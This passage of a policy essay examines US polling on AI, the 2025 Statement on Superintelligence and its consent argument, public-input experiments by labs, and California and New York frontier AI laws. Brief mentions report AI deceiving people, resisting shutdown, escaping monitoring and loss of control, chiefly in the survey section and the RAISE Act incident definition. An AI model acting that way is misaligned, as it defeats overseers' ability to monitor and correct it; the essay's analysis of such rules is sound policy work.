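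AI also ranks low on other measures of salience. Blue Rose placed it 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, though its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. On election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving at most about three in ten who named anything else, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, even though most supported a pause.

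Blue Rose objects to ranking the issues separately, arguing that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat, with AI as a new tool for a system already rigged for the elite. Its polling gives this some support, since 79 percent of respondents worried that government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. A voter with that fear could easily rank the economy first. But most voters in November were also concerned about gas and grocery prices, which have little to do with AI, so it would be a mistake to count the economy's high ranking as hidden demand for AI policy. Blue Rose also tests political messages for their effect on Democratic support, and its interpretation suits a party that wants to campaign on affordability.

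Even if AI ranks low on average, a small group of voters may care about it intensely. If 3 percent of voters in a district chose their representative mainly on AI, they could decide a close race, unlike the 60 percent who agree with them but vote on other issues. None of these polls measures how many such voters there are or which side they would take. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 percent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but they were predicting other people's priorities, and most had other priorities themselves.

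### What these opinions can move in a legislature

Most people want government to do more about AI, but few treat the issue as a priority, so public opinion mostly gives lawmakers permission to act. Because 65 percent of the public and 53 percent of Republicans say that government has done too little, a legislator from either party can vote for a safety rule without much fear of losing an election over it. This helps when a bill already has a sponsor and the remaining members are looking for a reason not to oppose it. But public opinion puts little pressure on a committee chair who never schedules the bill, because hardly anyone will base their vote on whether a hearing was held.

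The polls also leave open most of what a law would contain. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. Eight in ten adults want AI under human control, and a senator could respond with voluntary testing, mandatory testing, licensing or a ban. The AI Policy Institute found that respondents preferred required to voluntary government review by 65 to 22 percent, but few voters would follow a bill closely enough to notice if a committee removed the word "required". The choice among these measures then falls to the people who do follow the bill, including the labs' lobbyists and the safety groups, and Culpepper found that business usually wins under these conditions.

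Neither party has yet claimed AI as its issue. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better or worse than Trump, AI regulation had the smallest partisan gap, though it was still 65 points. The political scientist Matt Levendusky thinks a party could benefit by convincing the public that it has the right approach. Trust in the two parties is almost tied, so either could try. Both could also reasonably wait, because months spent on AI, the thirteenth-ranked issue, would leave less time for the top one.

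Lawmakers who would rather not act can also find polls to support their position. Questions about giving up speed for safety produced both the 80 to 9 result for keeping safety rules and the 43 to 35 result for staying at the frontier, and a staff member can put either in a briefing. This probably makes polls less persuasive on AI and gives more weight to the signals that Kingdon found officials already rely on, such as letters, meetings and activists. Those signals are harder to produce than a favorable poll question, and they come from people who don't rank AI last among issues.

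## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the argument that building needs consent

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that is far better than any person at nearly every kind of mental work.

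Earlier public statements on AI had not set such a condition. In its March 2023 pause letter, the institute complained that unelected technology leaders were making the decisions, but it did not make the pause depend on public support. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and proposed no policy. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, places it between those two because it would forbid superintelligence but not ordinary models.

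### Who signed and who did not

The statement's first signers agree about little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and Meghan, and an adviser to the Pope. Some lawmakers also signed, including Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, and several British and European parliamentarians.

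More than 65,000 people had signed when the institute published its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The total later passed 100,000, including at least 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

No chief executive of a leading American lab signed the statement. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) listed as signatories six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in the corporate leadership. It listed nobody from Meta or xAI. Peng Zhang of the Chinese lab z.AI was the only chief executive among the eight companies listed who signed.

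Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had written to the heads of all the major US developers without expecting them to agree, and they ignored his request. He told reporters that they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going", according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. That is a sympathetic guess, and some of them may think the statement is wrong. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* points out that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei has wished for more time.

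Nine months after the launch, Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki did sign a weaker request called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees of leading labs used it to ask the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. The signers did not commit to slowing down.

### What would count as buy-in

The institute did not specify which public has to buy in, how large a majority counts as "strong", or who would measure support. Such details can decide the outcome. In 2005, 57.7 percent of voters in a British Columbia referendum favored a new voting system designed by a citizens' assembly, but the old system stayed because the provincial government had set the threshold at 60 percent. If buy-in were measured by a poll, a change of wording could easily move the result by more than that 2.3-point gap. It is also unclear what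 would happen if the public agreed, the ban ended, and the public then changed its mind.

Companies might also try to create the buy-in themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to sell the public on AGI because people would otherwise be angry and not let it be built. If a rule counted only the level of support, a company could satisfy it with a good enough advertising campaign.

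Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan that summer, objected to the statement's vagueness. He argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would require a global organization with almost unchecked power. Tegmark replied that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". That is a fair defense of a petition, but legislators who took up the demand had to define its terms.

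Ball's objection to the scientific condition is harder to answer. He could not see how researchers would show that superintelligence is safe if they were forbidden to do much of the work that leads to it. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove it safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* concludes that the ban is effectively permanent because neither condition can be cleanly met. That seems too strong for the public buy-in condition, since a legislature could define buy-in as a vote with a stated threshold. Until one does, opponents of superintelligence can maintain that public support isn't strong enough.

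### The institute's survey

The institute released a survey three days before the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, including improving their own capabilities. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and that critics warned of "extreme risks".

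Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 64 percent of respondents were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, 16 percent were "ambiguous" and 16 percent were "bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 percent into the 30 percent of respondents who thought no one should ever develop it and the 34 percent who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Transformer discloses that the institute donates to its publisher.

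The larger group was therefore asking for something close to the statement's scientific condition. None of the answers that the institute reported made development depend on public agreement, so the survey measured how much buy-in existed in 2025 without testing whether people wanted it to be a requirement. (The 2026 poll for Alex Bores's organization did find support for letting the public decide.)

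Tegmark summarized the results by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone as an opponent of the race except the 5 percent who wanted development "as quickly as possible". It therefore includes people who gave ambiguous answers, people who were unsure, and about 11 percent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, even though roughly those processes led to the race.

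Respondents readily agreed with the statements they read about regulation. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Yet "regulation like software" was more popular than the pause, so at least 37 percent of respondents must have supported both heavy regulation and the light regulation that software gets. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was the most popular option in that group too.

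Among respondents who scored high on a test of knowledge about AI's current abilities, 72 percent did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. But the test counted as correct the claims that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people inclined to believe alarming claims about AI would tend to score higher.

The institute that sponsored the survey has a stake in the issue, having launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules in February 2026. The survey still deserves some weight, because the firm published its definitions and polls by others also find most Americans wary of superintelligence.

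### The argument from consent

"Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK", the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said at the launch. The complaint rests on an argument that has four steps:

1. The labs' plans expose everyone to a serious risk.
2. Imposing a serious risk on people requires their consent, or the consent of a body that legitimately speaks for them.
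3. Neither has been given.
4. So building should wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström offers an analogy in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). A taxi driver reaches a rising drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Nearly any passenger would refuse, and Häggström notes that the driver did at least ask them.

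### Disputed estimates of the risk

Nobody knows the odds for AI, whereas everyone knows them in the taxi example. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, by no specified date. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on any such figure, because there are no past extinctions to count and no tested theory for calculating the odds.

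The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors break the case for catastrophe into two claims, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who doubts either claim can reject the forecast of catastrophe. But the argument from consent does not depend on that forecast. A surgeon who does not know whether an operation kills one patient in ten or one in a thousand must still explain that uncertainty and ask for the patient's consent.

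Some risks are too small to require public consent. Häggström would not object to a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of disaster, which is far below the risk of crossing a street. A one-in-a-million chance is harder to dismiss, because a risk of that size of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström is wary of relying on this calculation, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange conclusions elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his own limit, which he calls his "Faust parameter", at 2 percent for AI development as a whole. If that limit applied to each new model separately, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases, each with an independent 2 percent risk, would be just under half.

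Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small, and *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) likewise puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. Without some limit, that rule would let anyone block a project by imagining a disaster. But some of the warnings about AI come from developers themselves, which is a good reason to take the risk seriously enough to require them to address it.

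### Technologies that spread without a vote

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and cellphones, had ever met the statement's conditions. Cars are the hardest case for advocates of consent, because hardly anyone thinks the first carmakers should have held a referendum, even though road crashes kill more than a million people a year, many of them pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

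Philosophers call a general form of this objection the paralysis problem. Almost everything people do puts someone else at slight risk, so if each person could refuse every risk, nobody could drive to work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson applies this to large engineering projects, and thinks it is wrong to speak of "informed consent" unless everyone affected has a veto. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent through democratic procedures, which would bind people who voted no.

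A right against risk can be defined so that it does not forbid driving. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers setting a threshold below which a risk violates no one's rights, or no longer treating the right as absolute. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also takes account of the rights of people who impose risks, who would be unable to act if all risk were banned. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a further test, under which it is wrong to risk harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. Cars do reasonably well on this test for society as a whole, although individual deaths cannot be repaired. Towns could set speed limits after the first accidents, courts could award damages, and legislatures could later require seat belts, whereas extinction would leave nobody to respond.

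People have also sometimes voted on technologies. In November 1978 Austrians held a referendum on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and 50.5 percent voted no. The plant never opened. By contrast, Manhattan Project physicists asked no one outside the project before carrying out the first nuclear test in July 1945, though they had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A report on the question the following year found the danger very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable".

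### Use and elections as consent

The popularity of chatbots is weak evidence of consent to superintelligence, regardless of what users know or intend. People tacitly consent to something only if they can refuse it and their refusal makes some difference. A person can escape many of a social network's effects by leaving it, but canceling a ChatGPT subscription doesn't reduce their risk from superintelligence.

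A better case for the labs is that elected governments have heard the warnings and chosen to go ahead. When the statement came out, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Both men worked for a president Americans had elected, so on this view the public's own government had already rejected the argument.

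Häggström would not accept that as consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. Few policies could meet that standard. Americans never fought an election over whether to permit commercial aviation, for example. A more ordinary standard would be a law, passed after open hearings, that expressly authorized companies to build superintelligence under stated conditions. Congress has passed no such law, so the claim that consent is missing holds even by this easier standard.

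### People who would say yes

Some people would gladly accept the risk, and a ban would override them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) criticizes the passage as overoptimistic. Failing to invent a cure is not murder, but the 16 percent who supported superhuman AI in the institute's survey would amount to more than 40 million American adults. Making them wait would also impose a harm on them without their consent, and anyone with a fatal disease could die waiting.

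Many signers answer that controllable tools built for particular problems can deliver the medical benefits without superintelligence. Such tools may deliver many of these benefits, but nobody knows how many, and Amodei's hopes for medicine rest on much more general systems. The better reply is that patients can accept a risk only for themselves. A person with a year to live might sensibly take a 10 percent chance of immediate death for a cure, as some surgical patients do, but could not accept that risk for the neighbors' children. One signer also argues in *the perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone will carry the risks and only some will benefit.

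This justifies some delay, but delay would also harm the sick. A fifty-year ban would harm them far more than a three-year ban, and the statement sets no limit on how long the ban could last.

### One country's voters and everyone else

The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick, says that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Letting American voters decide through Congress would be an improvement, but the roughly 96 percent of people who live outside the United States would still be exposed to the risk without having had a vote.

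States have faced a smaller version of this problem. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over nuclear tests in the Pacific, whose fallout was drifting across their territory. The court asked France to avoid further fallout while it considered the case, but France continued testing. In 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court dropped the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful. Australia and New Zealand got roughly what they wanted, but did not establish a right to be asked before such tests took place.

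No world body can consent for everyone, so a treaty among governments is the nearest practical substitute. Americans may be more open to a treaty than their rivalry with China suggests. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, respondents leaned toward partnerships, although 72 percent of the sample rated US leadership in AI at six or higher on a ten-point scale. A treaty would need enforcement, however, and the powerful global organization that Ball fears would itself need the consent of the people it governed.

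The lack of a treaty also weakens the step from "no one has consented" to "building should wait". The fact that a rival would have imposed the same unauthorized risk does not morally excuse a lab for imposing it. But if one country stops and a less careful one continues, people in both still face the risk, and the country that stopped has less influence over it. The argument therefore supports a joint halt more strongly than a halt by one country.

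### Attempts to collect considered views

Ordinary polls record what people think before they have studied a question, while deliberative methods are meant to show what they would think afterward. In a citizens' assembly, organizers choose members by lottery, and the members hear evidence over several weekends before voting on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, spends a few days reading briefing papers, hearing from experts and talking in small groups, and then answers the questionnaire again.

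The influence of such groups has depended on who convened them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments in recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, after Harvard planned a new laboratory for them. A board of residents without expertise in the field then studied the issue for months. It recommended letting the work proceed under stricter safeguards than the federal ones, and the council made those safeguards law in February 1977. The residents' advice mattered because the council had legal power over the laboratories. Ireland later asked an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly recommended lifting the ban, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed.

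In 2016, Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to "elect representatives to a new governance board", but the election never took place. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* cites the remark against him.

In May 2023, OpenAI instead offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. It received nearly a thousand applications from 113 countries. One of the winning teams asked 500 Americans what ChatGPT should consider when, for example, a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. OpenAI had said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. In January 2024 it set up a small team to collect public input on its models' behavior. In 2025 it asked about a thousand people around the world to judge how its models should respond, then changed parts of its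 written rules for the models. Participants could influence what ChatGPT said if OpenAI agreed with them, but they had no authority over whether the company trained a more powerful model.

Anthropic's project with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, published in October 2023, came closer to letting the public write a rule. About 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to vote on short principles for a chatbot and propose their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers compiled the principles that won support across differing groups of voters into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A small model trained on the public's version performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias.

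Anthropic did not put that model on the market. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a much longer one written mainly by its own staff. The participants had no say in the size of Anthropic's models, the pace of its research, or whether it should try to build "powerful AI".

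That same October, Meta and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford ran a deliberative poll in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed online how chatbots should behave. Meta treated their answers as advice. Governments have experimented on a smaller scale. In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, it had 60 randomly chosen residents spend three weekends considering the future of AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act, and the residents' recommendations did not bind the governments that received them or any frontier lab.

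## State bills in California and New York

California and New York passed the first American state laws written specifically for frontier labs. In each state, the legislature approved a strong bill, the governor objected, and a narrower version became law. Pollsters asked voters about one of these bills, California's Senate Bill 1047, at least seven times in 2024, in addition to asking about AI in general.

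### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, and modified versions on which another company had spent $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. By estimates at the time, no existing model had cost $100 million to train.

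The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to turn their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety if the developer had ignored its own plan or fallen short of the industry's best practices. Developers would not have needed a license or any other approval to train or release a model.

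The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. OpenAI, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the main business associations opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

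Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed it the next day. The American Prospect calculated that the letter's first three signers, who represent parts of Silicon Valley, had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors, other software companies and their employees. The donations don't prove much about motive, since anyone representing Silicon Valley would hear from AI companies anyway. State legislators were much less divided. The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, and the Assembly's first count in August was 41 to 9.

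### Competing polls on the same bill

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which a co-sponsor of SB 1047 commissioned in May, found 77 percent support for the bill. In July, the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 59 percent support. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision in which more people opposed the bill than supported it. Rosenblatt (2024) gives the poll's full wording in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

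After critics complained about its earlier questions, AIPI wrote a new survey with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill and was then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the September results.

| Poll, 2024 | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Safety tests for the most powerful systems, to prevent catastrophes; no opposing argument | 77% | not given |
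| AIPI, July | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency and fines for small startups; only opposing arguments | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits and a state board; arguments from both sides, agreed with a critic | 62% | 25% |

Rosenblatt's question never mentioned safety. Respondents read that the law would require "small startup companies" to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars if they failed to "implement orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state and take jobs with them. Just before that, they had read that AI could create up to 11 million new jobs in California within five years, more than half the number of jobs the state then had. Wiener called the survey a "push poll", one designed to spread a message instead of measuring opinion. A spokeswoman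 for the Chamber replied that the question came from the bill's language on penalties.

The Chamber's point about the agency was fair, because the bill still included a new Frontier Model Division when the poll took place. Its point about startups was much weaker. The bill could have covered a company that spent $10 million modifying someone else's very large model, but few people would consider such a company small.

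David Binder Research's question was slanted the other way. The firm named biological weapons and a power grid shutdown as possible harms and told respondents that companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards", but did not mention any cost.

The wording that AIPI and Ball agreed on is the most useful test of AIPI's earlier results. In AIPI's July question, opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound unreasonable. In the September question, they instead made an argument that Ball's side actually used, that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. Respondents supported the bill by 62 to 25 percent, close to the 65 to 25 that AIPI had found on its own in early August. So AIPI's phrasing of the opposing case does not seem to have produced the majority.

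No pollster randomly assigned these wordings within a single sample, so the size of each phrase's effect is unknown. But the 34-point difference between Rosenblatt's figure and the September one is too large to be sampling error, and the most likely cause is whether people learned what the bill was for.

Support also shrank as the September questions went on. Respondents sided with the bill's supporters by 54 to 28 percent when asked whose arguments they agreed with, but by only 48 to 33 percent after seeing the names of prominent people and groups on each side. These questions are not identical to the first one, but the answers suggest that a well-funded opposition campaign could have narrowed the gap considerably.

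The polls also seemed to conflict on whether a state should regulate AI at all. Rosenblatt's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51 to 25 percent. In the September poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress didn't act, and 34 percent wanted only the federal government to act. Both results may be right, since a person can prefer a national rule but still want a state rule if there is no national one.

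### The veto

The bill's supporters used polls to defend particular clauses. AIPI's August release, *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* (2024), covered each of Anthropic's proposed amendments. Among respondents, 56 percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16 percent wanted to remove it. By 69 to 17 percent, they preferred that the state enforce safety standards before any harm occurred rather than hold companies liable afterward, as Anthropic proposed. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the unamended text.

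Wiener dropped the division anyway, less than two weeks later. That was probably sensible, because a bill that Anthropic could accept had a better chance of becoming law, and few of the 56 percent would ever know about the division.

The final decision on SB 1047 was Governor Newsom's. In September a co-sponsor of the bill released a YouGov poll in which 80 percent of registered voters nationwide wanted him to sign it, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Among the bill's opponents, Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist who was a friend of Newsom's, and Y Combinator hired one with close ties to him. A group of trade associations and think tanks sent a joint letter urging a veto, described in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

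AIPI's own July survey shows why Newsom had little to fear from opinion polls. Although 59 percent of respondents supported the bill, only 52 percent said he should sign it, and only 47 percent wanted their representatives to vote for it. Forty-seven percent also said that a state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. Newsom also could not run for governor again.

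Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller and more specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the claim that the state had no role. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, so a voter who wanted "more regulation" could reasonably think that Newsom had provided it.

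His first objection, that small models can be dangerous too, seems unlikely to be his real reason, because it supports a broader law. A year later he signed a bill that used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and placed its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The second bill differed mostly in requiring less of those companies.

### SB 53, the second California bill

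After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its advice in June 2025. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow that advice (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

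SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also submit risk summaries to the state for models it uses only internally. This matters for automated AI research because a lab could rely on such a model for months before releasing it.

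SB 53 lost several provisions before it became law. The July 2025 version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying and reports that lawmakers also traded away liability provisions. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or for failing to follow its own framework, but the law does not make the company liable for a catastrophe.

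Late amendments also narrowed the protections for whistleblowers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The strongest protections now cover employees whose job involves managing critical safety risks and exclude contractors. In AIPI's August 2024 poll, which presented almost exactly this choice for a different bill, 69 percent of respondents wanted contractors included.

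### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it. After lobbying from the tech industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She objected in a memo that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*).

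Governor Kathy Hochul avoided a veto through a New York procedure that let her sign the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it the following year. She signed the amendments, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on March 27, 2026. They repeal the first version and replace it with a new one, much of it copied from California's law.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
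|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties, besides training compute | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
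| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such rule | No such rule |

The change in the last row matters most for public consent. The June version would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release, even if its developer disagreed. Under the amended version, developers judge the danger themselves and report their conclusions.

Under the amended law, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, since the law gives the office no power to reject a company because its model is unsafe.

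The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 hurt nobody physically, and some of them might not have qualified, although many people would consider them what such a law is for.

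### The industry's case and the sponsors' reply

The industry's main complaint is that each state writes its own rules. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach to avoid "an increasingly fragmenting AI regulatory framework". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that SB 1047 was premature and would duplicate federal work and stifle progress. Compliance takes lawyers and engineers, and a company that has to follow fifty different statutes might spend more on paperwork than on safety.

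The argument about conflicting requirements is weak for the two laws that passed. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both. New York's office may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Cost is also a weak objection, because the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

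A better objection is that one state's rules can affect people in other states. A White House official told Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Labs are unlikely to build one model for California and another for Texas, so California's rules affect Texans who never voted for Wiener. Labs also make decisions that affect Texans without anyone voting on them.

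Gounardes answered that innovation and safety "don't have to be at odds". Senator Scott Wiener argued that SB 53 merely writes the companies' voluntary commitments into law and puts every competitor under the same rules. That is an effective reply to the charge of excessive cost, but if Wiener is right, the leading labs would have to change little. Their promises do become enforceable, because breaking a published framework is now a violation. However, New York lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

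### Why the second texts were narrower

The bills in both states went through roughly the same steps. A sponsor wrote an ambitious bill, and in California the sponsor's allies commissioned polls on its text. Large majorities in the legislature passed the bill, and polls made it safer for them to vote yes. The companies then concentrated on the governor, who was the only person who could still stop it and would lose few votes by doing so. California's legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with two-thirds of each house, but it had not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

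Neither governor wanted to be seen doing nothing, however. Newsom had written that "safety protocols must be adopted", so he would have found it awkward to veto a modest bill based on his own experts' advice. Public opinion probably made a second veto politically riskier. It probably had much less influence on audits, penalties and liability. Culpepper found that business usually wins on details of this kind.

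A more favorable explanation is that the second bills were better. The working group had studied the subject for months, and disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for writing stricter rules later. This may be true of the reporting duties, but it doesn't explain why the penalty was cut to one-tenth of the original.

The method has since spread to Massachusetts, where WGBH (2026) reported in July on a poll testing nine parts of a bill before the legislature. Respondents generally supported all of them, including penalties of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum California adopted as a compromise. Illinois has already enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

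### Enforcement and revision in 2026

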